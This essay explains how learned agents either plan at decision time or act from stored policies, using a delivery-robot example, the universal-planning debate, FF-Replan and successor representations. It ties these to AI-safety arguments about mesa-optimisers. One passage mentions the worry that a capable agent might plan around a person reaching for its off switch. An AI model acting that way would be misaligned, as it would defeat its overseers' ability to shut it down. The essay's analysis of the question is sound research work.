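# Whether learned agents plan at decision time or store precomputed strategies, and what this implies for consequentialism

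## Two ways of choosing an action, and what consequentialism means here

In decision-time planning, an agent chooses an action by working out, at the moment of choosing, what the available courses of action would lead to. The alternative is to use a stored response, an action or strategy that training fixed in advance and that the agent applies without working out its consequences again. Engineers build artificial agents of both kinds, and many systems combine them. But when a neural network learns its task from reward, nobody picks the method, and it can be hard to tell which one the network uses. The difference affects how much computation an agent needs and how it handles unfamiliar situations. It also matters in AI safety, where some writers have long argued that agents able to plan around obstacles will come to select their actions for the effect on some outcome. Writers in that field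 call this "consequentialism", a word they took from ethics and gave a different meaning.

### A robot and a shut door

Consider a delivery robot that carries parcels from a building's loading bay to a laboratory on the far side. The rooms are joined by doors, and there are several routes to the laboratory. On most days the robot goes along the corridor, through the storeroom and into the laboratory. Today the door between the corridor and the storeroom is shut.

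Suppose first that the robot works by stored responses. Training has left it with a rule that pairs sensor readings with movements. In the corridor, it drives to the storeroom door, and in the storeroom, it drives to the laboratory door. If shut doors came up often enough in training, the rule also covers a shut storeroom door, and the robot immediately turns back and goes through the office, with no more computation than usual. If they never came up, the robot does whatever the rule happens to give for a shut door, which may be to keep pushing against it.

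A planning robot carries a map of the building. It removes the shut door from the map, predicts the length of the two remaining routes, through the office or around by the courtyard, and takes the shorter one. It needs no training on this particular door. But it has to do the computation while it stands in the corridor, and the result is only as good as the map. If builders walled up the office last week and the map doesn't show it, the robot may still try to go that way.

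A *state* is the part of the agent's situation that bears on its choice. For the robot, this is its position, its destination and which doors are shut. A *policy* is the rule that takes the agent from its state to its action, whatever the mechanism. The stored pairs are a policy, and so is "compare the routes on the floor plan and take the first step of the shortest". A *world model* is whatever in the agent predicts the consequences of an action. *Search* means generating several candidate actions or plans and comparing them before choosing. A *heuristic* is a rule that usually gives a good action without checking its consequences, such as "take the open door nearest to the laboratory".

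*Reinforcement learning*, the usual way of training such agents, adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects more of a numerical reward, such as one point for each parcel delivered. The *training distribution* is the set of situations that come up in training and how often each occurs. *Training compute* is the computation used to produce the policy, and *decision compute* is the computation used for each choice the agent makes afterwards. An agent that relies on stored responses uses nearly all of its compute in training, while an agent that plans uses a good part of it when making decisions.

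### Planning between decisions

An agent can have a world model without planning at decision time. In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto distinguish decision-time planning from background planning. In decision-time planning, the agent begins computing when it meets a state, chooses an action for that state, and starts again at the next one. In background planning, the agent uses its model between decisions to improve its policy over many states, then acts directly from the improved policy.

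An algorithm called Dyna-Q, from *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a draft chapter of the textbook, shows how background planning works. Dyna-Q keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total reward to come if the agent takes action a in state s. Apart from an occasional random move, it takes the action with the highest number. After each real step from s to a new state s′, with reward r, it corrects the entry:

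Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, α sets the size of the correction, and γ, a little below 1, makes later reward count for less. Dyna-Q also records in a second table, its world model, that taking a in s led to s′ and r. Before the next real step, it draws n state-action pairs from memory, looks up their results in the model and applies the same correction to these simulated steps. In a maze of 47 squares, an agent that learned only from real steps (n = 0) needed about 25 runs to reach near-optimal performance. With n = 5 it needed about five, and with n = 50 it needed three.

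So background planning can save a lot of experience, but it helps less when an agent's usual path is blocked. In another of the chapter's mazes, Dyna agents learned a short path round a barrier. After 1,000 steps, the experimenters closed that path and opened a longer one at the other end. The agents wandered behind the barrier without reward for a while before they found the new opening. Any agent would have faced some of that delay, because no agent's model could include the opening until the agent had found it. In a further maze, the old path stayed open and a shorter one appeared, but two of the three agents never switched to it. Their models contained no shortcut, so the more they planned, the less likely they were to step that way.

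Zhao's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a general trade-off between background and decision-time planning. Background planning requires little computation while the agent is acting, because the extra computation happens offline. However, it cannot immediately adapt the agent's behaviour to a state it has just encountered, as decision-time planning can if the model is accurate.

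### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, draws a similar line in terms from Bayesian statistics. A direct optimiser computes a solution to the problem in front of it, there and then. Write M(s, p) for the outcome that the robot's world model predicts if the robot follows plan p from state s, and U for a score on outcomes. The robot then looks for

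p* = argmax over p of U(M(s, p)),

the plan whose predicted outcome scores highest, and takes its first step. An amortised optimiser starts instead from a collection of problems and solutions, (s₁, a₁) to (s_N, a_N), and fits a function f with adjustable parameters φ:

φ* = argmin over φ of Σ L(f_φ(s_i), a_i),

where L measures how far the function's answer lies from the known solution. Fitting is expensive, but afterwards a new problem costs only one evaluation of f. The cost of fitting is spread over all the later uses, hence "amortised". Reinforcement learning rarely has a ready collection of solutions, so its amortised methods use reward as the source of corrections, as Dyna-Q does in its table.

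Extra computation also helps the two kinds of optimiser in different ways. With unlimited compute, a direct optimiser finds the best solution to its problem, while an amortised one learns the best possible description of the solutions in its data, which may not include the best one. In Millidge's chess example, a program that searches the tree of possible moves needs only the rules and a very large amount of computing, whereas an amortised player would have to see millions of games. Most working systems combine the two approaches. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, searches at every move, but a learned policy narrows down which moves to examine, and a learned estimate of who is winning means it doesn't have to play each line to the end. People also seem to combine them, acting on autopilot in familiar tasks but able to plan in hard, novel ones.

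Millidge associates direct optimisation with agents that have a world model and amortised optimisation with agents that lack one. Dyna-Q does not fit this pairing, because it has a model but still looks up its actions in a table. The relevant distinction is what an agent computes when it chooses an action, so Dyna-Q counts as acting by stored responses.

### Consequentialism as a kind of cognition

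In moral philosophy, consequentialism is a family of theories that determine whether an act is right "solely based on real or expected consequences" (*Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*). The AI literature uses the word for a way of choosing actions, whether or not those actions are right. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines it as selecting policies by their predicted consequences. The agent does X because it predicts that X will lead to an outcome Y and it prefers Y. By this definition, a chess program that searches many moves ahead is a consequentialist within the game, and so is a robot that plans its route to break as many windows as possible. A moral philosopher who believes that only consequences matter is not a consequentialist in this sense while walking to work out of habit.

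In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Producing good results is not enough. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but does not search for ways to do so, because its designer has already done that. A trained network that does search in this way is a *learned optimiser*, for which they coined the term "mesa-optimiser".

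Arbital uses the term "pseudoconsequentialist" for cases between the bottle cap and the chess program. A network that plays the video game Pong may contain no forecast of what happens if the paddle moves up. It repeats the moves that won before, and they keep winning because the game stays the same. Natural selection is another example, since it shapes whole organisms around reproduction without forecasting anything. The difference between forecasting and repeating what worked shows when the environment changes. For example, when people began using birth control, their genes still reflected past conditions.

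Learned optimisation and consequentialist cognition overlap, but a network can have the first without the second. Millidge mentions evidence that language models can learn to solve linear regression problems, possibly by running an iterative procedure such as gradient descent internally. A network doing that would be searching for a line that fits some points, not choosing an action for its effects, so evidence of search inside a network is not by itself evidence of consequentialism.

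### Wanting, seen from outside

Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, says that an AI "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it causes that outcome from a wide range of starting points and despite a wide variety of obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might well start to talk about its goals, whatever mechanism produced the behaviour. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. Soares argues that skill at long tasks comes with it, but he makes no claim about internal states.

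This kind of wanting can exist without internal planning. Suppose an engineer works out the best move toward the laboratory for every room and every combination of shut doors, and stores the results in the delivery robot as a table. The robot will then reach the laboratory from any room, as long as some route remains open. By Soares's definition it wants to get there, at least within that building, even though the engineer did all the forecasting and the robot does none. Planning can also exist without much wanting. A second robot might compare every route before it leaves the loading bay, set off on the best one, and stop for good at the first door that shuts in front of it.

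### What behaviour gives away

The engineer's trick works for any planner that always gives the same action in the same state, and for any finite set of states. Running the planner on each state and recording its action produces a table that behaves identically on those states. Nobody could tell from a record of states and actions in the set whether the planner or the table produced it. This is why Hubinger and colleagues treat being an optimiser as a property of a system's internal structure, not of its input-output behaviour.

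The amount of computation an agent uses per decision is one clue to how it chooses actions. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned controller with the cross-entropy method, a search that samples many candidate plans and repeatedly narrows in on the best. On PushT, a benchmark in which the agent pushes a block into place, the controller succeeded in 88% of trials and the search in 90% when each carried out five blocks of actions before replanning. The controller drafts a plan, runs it through a world model and corrects it three times, which takes 20 predicted steps per plan, compared with 45,000 for the search. Both methods use a world model, so this result doesn't compare a precomputed strategy with planning, but it does show that similar success rates can come from very different amounts of computation.

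An agent's behaviour in new situations is better evidence of whether it plans, but it isn't conclusive. A neural network is not a literal table, and it outputs an action even in states that never came up in training. According to Millidge, how good that action is depends entirely on how well the fitted function generalises. Search at decision time lets an agent adapt to states outside its training distribution because it evaluates the alternatives afresh, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). But a learned world model is also a fitted function and may fail in the same unfamiliar states. A stored rule can also be general, such as "follow the wall until you come to an open door", which will get a robot past many doors it has never met. Getting round a new obstacle is therefore some evidence that a robot plans, but learning more requires looking inside the network.

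### Three questions

Arguments about learned agents and consequentialism often run together three questions that need separate answers.

Which method is more efficient depends on how many different situations can arise, how often each recurs, and how much a short delay matters. If one door in the building is occasionally shut, one extra stored response is enough to handle it. But if dozens of doors may be shut in any combination, there are too many combinations to store a response for each, and computing a route on the spot is likely to be more efficient.

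Training that rewards successful deliveries does not directly reward planning them. Millidge asks whether amortised optimisation will tend to build a direct optimiser inside the function it fits, because for some problems the best way to get the right answer is to solve them on the spot. Even if planning would be more efficient, training may not produce it, because training can only find solutions that the network's architecture allows and that small adjustments to its parameters can reach.

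Planning is consequentialist in a thin sense by definition, since an agent that picks a route for its predicted result is engaged in consequentialist cognition while it picks. But the robot may plan its way to the laboratory skillfully and have no preference about anything beyond the present parcel. The argument that worries people in AI safety needs the stronger claim that agents good at replanning come to pursue some outcome from one situation to the next, and to treat whatever stands in the way, including a person reaching for the off switch, as an obstacle to plan around, like a shut door.

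## The cost of storing a response to every obstacle and of planning after one appears

### Twenty doors

Suppose the delivery robot's building is a ten-by-ten grid of cells, with doors in 20 of the openings between neighbouring cells. Each door is open or shut. The robot learns by radio which doors are open before it sets off, no door moves during the journey, and the destination is always the laboratory.

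Twenty doors allow 2^20, or 1,048,576, layouts. A table of stored responses needs an entry for every cell in every layout, or about 10^8 entries. Each entry stores one of four directions, which takes two bits, so the whole table takes about 26 megabytes.

The planning robot has a map and a procedure called breadth-first search. Starting from the laboratory, the search labels every cell one step away with a 1, then every unlabelled neighbour of those cells with a 2, and so on until it has labelled every reachable cell. A cell has at most four neighbours, so the search makes at most about 400 neighbour checks. The robot then walks from each cell to a neighbour with a lower label.

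One search finds the best move from each of the 100 cells, so filling the table takes one search per layout, or about a million searches for 20 doors. A computer can run these in seconds, and storage is practical at this size. But each added door doubles both the table and the work. With 40 doors, the table takes 27 terabytes, and a computer making a billion checks a second needs five days to fill it. With 60 doors, it needs more than 14,000 years. A single search still takes at most 400 checks, however many of the openings have doors.

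Without the radio, the robot finds out whether a door is open only when it reaches it. Each door is therefore known to be open, known to be shut, or unknown. That makes 3^20 states of knowledge, about 3.5 billion, and the table needs 100 entries for each. A planner can instead treat every unknown door as open. It plans a route and follows it, and if it comes to a shut door, it marks that door on the map and searches again from where it stands. Each search after the first follows the discovery of another shut door, and there are only 20 doors, so a journey takes at most 21 searches, or 8,400 checks. If any route is open, the robot will eventually find it, though it may walk a long way first.

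### When storing pays

The comparison generalises. Let N be the number of situations the agent must be ready for, b the cost of working out and storing one response, r the cost of retrieving it, c the cost of planning once, and T the number of times the agent has to choose. Storing everything costs N·b + T·r in total, and planning every time costs T·c. Storing is cheaper when

T > N·b / (c − r).

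For the robot with the radio, each layout is a situation and each journey is a choice. Working out a stored response takes one search, as does planning a route, and retrieving a stored response takes almost no computation. Storing the whole table therefore saves computation only after about as many journeys as there are layouts. At 50 journeys a day, that takes 57 years, or 115 years if a twenty-first door is added.

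At the other extreme, the doors never move, so N is 1 and a robot that stores its first route is ahead by the second journey. Most buildings are somewhere in between. If all the doors are open on 95% of journeys, the robot can store the route for that layout and plan on the other 5%, which reduces the average from 400 checks to 20. The same test applies to each situation separately. If a situation makes up a fraction q of all choices, its response is worth storing when T·q > b / (c − r). This version of the test doesn't depend on the total number of possible situations. Even if a building allows a million layouts, a small table will supply nearly all the routes when a handful of layouts account for nearly every day.

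If a late answer is worth little, c has to include the value lost to the delay, and if the robot must act before any search could finish, it can't plan. And b is one search only if somebody computes the table from a map. An agent that learns by trial and error has to meet a layout, perhaps many times, before it finds a good response. But a learned rule may cover many layouts, which reduces the number of responses to learn. AI researchers argued in 1989 about how far rules can shrink the table.

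### Ginsberg's counting argument

In the late 1980s, several researchers proposed robots that would look up their actions instead of planning them. One of them, Marcel Schoppers, coined the term "universal plan" for a complete set of responses. Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately, which rules out "stop and think" as an entry. He argued that such plans would be impossibly large for any interesting problem, even if working them out took no effort.

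A plain table grows exponentially with the number of sensors, but tables can often be compressed. Ginsberg therefore considered plans written as Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each turn two yes-or-no inputs into one output. If an agent has *n* yes-or-no sensors, every combination of readings can occur, and the readings are enough to determine the right action, then the agent can face 2^*n* situations. If it acts by setting *a* on-off switches, it has 2^*a* possible outputs in each situation, so there are (2^*a*)^(2^*n*) different universal plans.

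Next he counted circuits. A gate with two inputs can be of 16 types. A circuit of g gates has 2g gate inputs and a switches to connect, and each connection can come from any of the g gates or n sensors. So there are at most 16^g · (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits of that size. There must be at least as many circuits as plans if every plan is to have one, and taking logarithms to base 2 turns this requirement into

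4g + (2g + a) · log₂(g + n) ≥ a · 2^n.

The left side grows only a little faster than g, so g has to grow almost as fast as 2^n. With a single switch, g is about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 15 billion for 40. Settling for roughly the right action doesn't help much, because even a circuit with a single switch, which only determines whether to act, needs an exponential number of gates.

Ginsberg supported this with examples. One was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has more than 9! (362,880) possible situations. Another used a scenario that Schoppers had offered in favor of preparing responses in advance, in which a baby wanders around moving the blocks that a robot is trying to stack. Ginsberg pointed out that a person whose first block keeps disappearing will soon try something new, such as carrying both blocks together or locking the baby in the bathroom.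 The best choice may depend on where the baby is and whose baby it is, so it is hard to see how a few rules about blocks could determine it.

His conclusion was narrower than his subtitle, "An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea", suggests. He accepted that approximate universal plans suit quick, unreflective tasks such as playing a video game. He also had no objection to preparing for every reasonably likely contingency, "or even for all the vaguely likely ones". When something else happens, such an agent must either replan or work within the limits its designers built in. The break-even test also favours storing the common cases.

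### The replies from Chapman and Schoppers

David Chapman, who with Phil Agre had written Pengi, a game-playing program that Ginsberg included in his criticism, replied in the same issue of *AI Magazine* with *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989). He objected that the counting argument is a proof about arbitrary functions and isn't specific to sensors and actions. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, since the number of possible images is exponential in the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure, so many combinations of inputs never occur, and simple categories can cover most of the rest. Pengi also keeps some internal state, so it doesn't fit Ginsberg's definition, which requires that actions depend only on current sensor readings.

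To make the point, Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that solves the fruitcake problem. It has a control circuit of 152 gates and a visual system that can place a few markers on the scene, move them and report what lies under them. Blockhead copies any stack of blocks in the scene. It puts one marker on the bottom block of the stack, a second on another block with the same letter, and a third on the top block of the pile containing that matching block. If the second and third markers are on different blocks, the matching block is covered, so Blockhead moves the top block of the pile to the table and checks again. Once the matching block is clear, Blockhead adds it to the copy, moves the first marker up one block and repeats the process. Chapman ran it with 45 blocks, which have 45! (about 10^56) configurations, and by his account it acts correctly in all of them.

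Blockhead uses stored responses, since it makes no predictions. It can be so small because it ignores nearly everything about the blocks. It moves any block that is in the way to the table, so one rule covers an astronomical number of states that a lookup table would list separately. A large number of states therefore doesn't by itself make a task impossible for stored responses.

Blockhead's task is easy, though. According to *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, finding some plan that reaches the goal in this kind of problem is quite easy, while finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large class of problems thought to have none. Blockhead only solves the easy version. Chapman also gave its visual system direct access to the program's record of the blocks, so it did not have to interpret an image. He conceded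 that Pengi was specific to its domain, did not improve with practice, and was "blind in the face of certain sorts of novel situations", and the person with the baby is in such a situation.

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends universal plans as caches that save time. By storing reactions to whole classes of situations, an agent uses more memory but responds faster. Schoppers disliked both extremes, storing everything and computing everything, but thought it worth using more memory than Ginsberg would. Schoppers had found a way to cut the time needed to find the right stored plan by about 30%, but Ginsberg suspected that most of the time went into working out what to do when there was no stored plan.

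Five years later, Schoppers also challenged Ginsberg's numbers. Ginsberg's estimate assumes that sensor readings are independent, so Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, recalculated it from the number of states w that can actually occur. The size of an average plan is then proportional to w / log w, which is still enormous. But universal plans for a world of N blocks, which has about N^N states, grew only as N^3. For ten blocks, that is a size on the order of a thousand for ten billion states. These plans stay small because their rules use variables. A rule about "whatever is on top of the block to be moved" applies to any block, so the plan doesn't need a separate rule for each one.

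*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguishes plans that specify an action for every situation from caches that cover only some situations and mostly hold the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg thought that he, Chapman and Schoppers all accepted this distinction. Chapman still rejected the compromise of attaching a reactive system to a classical planner, which he thought would combine the worst features of both. Later hybrids are evidence against his view, including AlphaGo, which very successfully combines a learned policy with search.

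### Short descriptions of large tables

Ginsberg's proof counts every function from situations to actions, nearly all of which are useless. Of the roughly 4^(10^8) ways to fill in the robot's table, almost none would get it to the laboratory. The useful table can be computed from a map and a goal. The map has 180 borders between neighbouring cells, each a wall, an opening or a door, so recording them takes about 285 bits. Naming the laboratory's cell takes another seven. A breadth-first search program of a few dozen lines can regenerate all 10^8 entries from this information, so the short description of the policy is the planner itself.

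Ginsberg recognized that a computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates, and he asked why the proof didn't show that planning was impossible too. He answered that people evidently can solve such problems by "figuring out what to do", and that this works only because the world behaves in predictable ways. Chapman took up this point because the regularities that make planning possible might also make a stored policy small.

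A policy for the robot's building can be both compact and fast. An engineer could wire the search into a fixed circuit with 99 rounds. In each round, every cell compares its label with those of its neighbours. The circuit makes about 40,000 comparisons in total, far fewer than the table's 10^8 entries, and gives the answer quickly. This doesn't show that training would find such a compact policy, and in harder problems a compact policy may be slow.

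Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, judged that the debate between Ginsberg and Schoppers had not formally settled the question, and set out to settle it. In their problems, a state is a list of facts, each true or false, and an action has conditions that must hold before the agent can take it and effects on those facts. They required a universal plan never to choose an impossible action, and to reach the goal in a finite number of steps whenever the goal is reachable.

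A plan with a response to every obstacle always exists if either memory or time is unlimited. With unlimited memory, it can be a decision tree that tests one fact after another, which is exponentially large but quick to read. With unlimited time, the agent can use a planner of fixed size to compute a shortest plan, take the first step, discard the rest and plan again. The planner has to find a shortest plan, because an agent that keeps replanning with longer ones may never reach its goal. Suppose an agent has to press a button in a room with a lamp. When the lamp is on, its planner returns "switch the lamp off, then press the button", and when the lamp is off, it returns "switch the lamp on, then press the button". Either plan would work if the agent finished it, but because the agent replans after every step, it will switch the lamp on and off forever.

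Jonsson and colleagues then showed that no universal plan can be both small and fast for every problem of this kind, unless the polynomial hierarchy, a structure in complexity theory, collapses, which is widely believed not to happen. "Small" and "fast" mean that size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof turns logical puzzles into planning problems. All puzzles with n variables share the same actions and goal, and the starting state encodes the particular puzzle. If the puzzle has a solution, the goal is reachable in at most 8n^3 + 2n steps. A small, fast universal plan for that goal would therefore be a small, fast solver for every puzzle with n variables.

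The result holds for any plan, even one that no computer could have produced. So for problems like these, even unlimited training compute could not produce a policy that is compact, quick and always successful. Planning at decision time doesn't avoid this limit, because the fixed-size planner is compact but may take exponentially long to choose a move on some problems. Problems with more structure can have a policy that meets all three conditions, as the doors do. The theorem also doesn't rule out a compact, quick policy that succeeds most of the time.

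If every action can be undone, an agent can also manage without a large table or a planner. Jonsson and colleagues proved that in such reversible problems, random moves will reach the goal with any desired probability short of certainty. Choosing each move takes little computation, but the number of moves may be exponential. That number is tolerable in a small world. By their bound, a robot moving at random through the 100 cells would need at most 18,000 steps on average to reach the laboratory, provided there is a route.

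### Planning when actions have uncertain results

Breadth-first search visits every cell, which is impossible when there are too many states to list. It also assumes that each action has one known result. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) addresses both problems with a planner that needs only a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state.

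From the current state, the planner tries each of its k actions C times in the simulator. From every state that results, it tries each action C times again, and so on to a depth of H steps. It then works back from the end, with V₀ = 0 and

V_h(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · (average of V_{h−1}(s′) over the C sampled states s′) ].

Here V_h(s) is the estimated value of being in state s with h steps still to go, R is the immediate reward, and γ discounts later rewards, as in Dyna-Q. The agent takes the action with the best estimate and discards the tree. Each choice takes time on the order of (kC)^H. This expression does not include the number of states in the world, and Kearns and colleagues proved that C and H need not depend on it either. The planner uses only the average value of what could happen next, which a small sample can estimate well even though it may miss many of the possible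 outcomes.

The computation grows exponentially with the planning depth. Suppose γ is 0.9 and no single reward exceeds 1, so that an agent can collect at most 10 in total, and suppose its total may fall short of the best possible by 1. Their formulas then require a depth of 79 steps and tens of billions of samples per action at every level, far beyond any computer. Only part of this excess comes from the generality of the proof. They also showed that any planner that relies only on a simulator must call it on the order of 2^H times in the worst case. An example is a tree of forking paths H steps deep, with a reward at the end of one path chosen at random. The planner gets no information along the way about where the reward is, so it has to try a large share of the ends.

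Storing a response to every situation takes a lot of memory when there are many situations, and planning takes a lot of computation when the relevant consequences lie many steps ahead. The robot needs much less computation because many of its paths lead to the same cells. Crossing the grid from one corner to the opposite one takes at least 18 steps, and there are 4^18, or about 69 billion, sequences of 18 moves. But the grid has only 100 cells, and breadth-first search processes each one only once. Kearns and colleagues also suggested merging branches in their planner when they reach the same state at the same depth. If only N₀ states are reachable, the tree then has at most N₀ nodes at each depth.

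They also suggested replacing the zeros at the ends of the branches with rough value estimates learned beforehand, which might make a shallower tree sufficient. This moves some of the computation from decision time to training, a tradeoff that researchers have since measured in board games.

### What replanning gives up

The robot without a radio treated every unknown door as open, which can make its average trip longer. Suppose it has two routes to the laboratory. The storeroom route takes 10 steps, but a door nine steps along is shut half the time. The courtyard route takes 14 steps and is always open. The robot tries the storeroom first. It arrives in 10 steps if the door is open, but if the door is shut it has to walk nine steps back and then 14 more, for a total of 32. Its average is 21 steps, compared with 14 if it always started with the courtyard. The courtyard is the better choice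 on average whenever the chance of a shut door is above 2 in 11.

As long as the robot can turn back, it loses only time. But if its battery lasts 20 steps, half of its journeys leave it stranded two steps into the courtyard route. Replanning can't help by then, because no plan will work any more.

The program FF-Replan (Yoon, Fern and Givan, *FF-Replan*, 2007) showed both how much replanning can achieve and where it fails. It uses FF, a fast planner for problems that don't involve chance, so it first removes the probabilities from a problem. One version keeps only the most likely result of each action. A later version turns every possible result into a separate action, as if the agent could choose which result occurs. FF finds a plan for the simplified problem, and FF-Replan follows it until something unexpected happens, then calls FF again. It saves the planned action for each state in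 a table so it doesn't have to plan twice for the same state.

In 2004 this crude method won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty, although most of the other entrants reasoned explicitly about probabilities. A later version of the method reached the goal in all 30 trials of each of the competition's 14 problems about stacking blocks and delivering boxes. Actions in these problems can fail, but the failures are recoverable, since a dropped block lands on the table and a lorry in the wrong city can drive on. The later version did not officially enter the 2006 competition, but in tests on that year's problems it beat the winner in eight of nine domains.

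In two of the 2004 problems, a car has to reach its destination along one of two routes, any drive carries a small risk of a flat tyre, and only one of the routes has spare tyres along it. In one version, the driver can phone for a spare at a cost, and FF-Replan succeeded in all 30 trials. In the other, a flat tyre with no spare ends the journey, and FF-Replan succeeded in only 7 of 30 trials, while one of its rivals succeeded in all 30.

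Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out what makes a problem hard for this kind of replanner. According to the summary in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), the problem must have more than one path to the goal, a real choice between those paths, and a dead end that the agent could make less likely by choosing differently. Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen, who can call for help, which is certain to work, or climb down without the ladder, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that keeps only the most likely result of each action predicts a safe climb and chooses it because it is the shorter plan. A planner that treats each result as a separate action and looks for the fewest steps also chooses to climb. Penalising unlikely results fixes this example but still gives poor plans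 in many others.

The weakness comes from planning as though nothing will go wrong and replanning if something does, which other kinds of decision-time planning avoid. A planner that simulates the climb ten times has less than a 1% chance of seeing no falls, so it would almost certainly call for help. An agent that stores its responses can be cautious too. If it were trained on thousands of simulated roofs, with a penalty for each death, it could learn to call for help without ever forecasting a fall. Yoon and colleagues tried to fix the weakness by adding simulation to FF-Replan. Before acting, their program simulates each available action several times, lets FF-Replan continue from each result, and compares the averages. On a 2006 problem in which putting down a block may set off an explosion, this did significantly better than FF-Replan alone, but it required many simulated runs for every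 real move.

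## Forms between a stored response and a full plan, and tests that tell them apart

An agent can store part of a calculation during training and finish it when it has to choose. What it stores determines which changes it can adjust to immediately and which it must first learn about by experience. Psychologists have used this difference for more than forty years to find out how animals and people choose.

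### Four ways to leave a corridor

The delivery robot is in a corridor with two doors. One leads to the storeroom and on to the laboratory, and the other leads to the office, which has doors to the workshop and the archive. A delivery earns 10 points in the laboratory, 6 in the workshop and 1 in the archive, and ends the trip. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ = 0.9. After training, the robot always goes from the storeroom to the laboratory and from the office to the workshop.

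In a table of action values like Dyna-Q's, the storeroom door is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because entering the storeroom earns nothing at first and 10 points a step later. The office door is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the robot takes the storeroom door. The table doesn't record that the 9 came from the laboratory.

A *successor representation*, an idea that the neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced, keeps predictions of future states apart from rewards. For each choice, it stores how much time the agent can expect to spend in each room afterwards, with later visits counting for less:

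M(s, a, s′) = Σ over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γ^t · P(the agent is in s′ after t + 1 moves).

The agent also stores R(s′), the reward for entering each room, and combines the two when it chooses:

Q(s, a) = Σ over s′ of M(s, a, s′) · R(s′).

For the storeroom door, M is 1 for the storeroom and 0.9 for the laboratory, which again gives 9. For the office door, M is 1 for the office, 0.9 for the workshop and 0 for the archive, which the robot never visits.

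A robot can also store a routine, such as "storeroom door, then laboratory door", and run it without choosing again halfway. It may also store where the routine ends. A planning robot stores only where each door leads and the reward in each room, and works out which doors to take when it is in the corridor.

An experimenter now changes one thing at a time. For each change, the experimenter carries the robot to the affected room and then back to the corridor, so the robot learns of the change only while in that room.

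If the laboratory's reward falls to 2, the table of action values still gives 9 for the storeroom door, so a robot using the table goes the wrong way. The successor representation gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for that door, so a robot using it takes the office door, as the planner does.

Suppose instead that the laboratory still gives a reward of 10 but its door is shut. The robot pushes against the door and corrects its entries for the storeroom. Its entries for the corridor stay unchanged, so both the table and the successor representation still give 9. Only the planner takes the shut door into account when choosing in the corridor and goes to the office.

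Finally, suppose the archive's reward rises to 20. Going there is now worth 18, but the successor representation still gives the office door a value of 5.4, because it predicts that the robot will turn into the workshop, as the robot always has.

| What the robot stores | Laboratory pays less | Laboratory door shut | Archive pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | Does not adjust | Does not adjust | Does not adjust |
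| Successor representation | Adjusts | Does not adjust | Does not adjust |
| Routines and where they end | Adjusts | Does not adjust | Adjusts if it has a routine for the archive |
| One-step map, used for planning | Adjusts | Adjusts | Adjusts |

The robots that fail can still learn. With a learning rate of 0.5, one wasted trip to the shut door cuts the 9 to 4.5, which is below the office's 5.4. On a longer route, the correction moves back only one room per trip, unless the robot also corrects the entries for the rooms it has just passed through. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025) found from reaction times that people rely heavily on this faster kind of correction.

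The successor representation takes more memory than a table of values. In the hundred-cell building of the previous section, with four moves per cell, a table for one layout has 400 values, while M has 40,000 entries. But choosing a move takes only four sums of a hundred products each, with no search.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated these changes in mazes based on the psychologist Edward Tolman's rat experiments. They also tested two improvements on the successor representation. In one, the agent recomputed its predictions from a one-step map before each choice, which let it find a way around a new barrier. But the predictions were still based on its previous behaviour, so it failed the equivalent of the archive problem.

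The other improvement was background planning, in which the successor agent replayed remembered steps to correct its predictions. After 10,000 replayed steps, it and Dyna-Q both passed all three tests. With too little replay, Dyna-Q failed all three, and the successor agent adjusted only to the simple change of reward. An animal or a machine that passes all three tests may therefore have planned before the test. To rule this out, experimenters have to leave no time for replay between the change and the test, or fill that time with a distracting task.

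### Devaluing the outcome

In 1981 the psychologists Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then made the rats averse to the pellets by pairing the pellets with illness. When the rats returned to the lever, it no longer delivered anything, so they had no chance to press it and get a pellet they now disliked. They pressed less anyway. A table of action values can't produce this result, because the value of pressing would stay high until the rat pressed and got something it disliked.

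Adams then varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after this *outcome devaluation*, but rats that had earned 500 pressed as much as rats that still liked the pellets. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it responds to devaluation and habitual if it doesn't.

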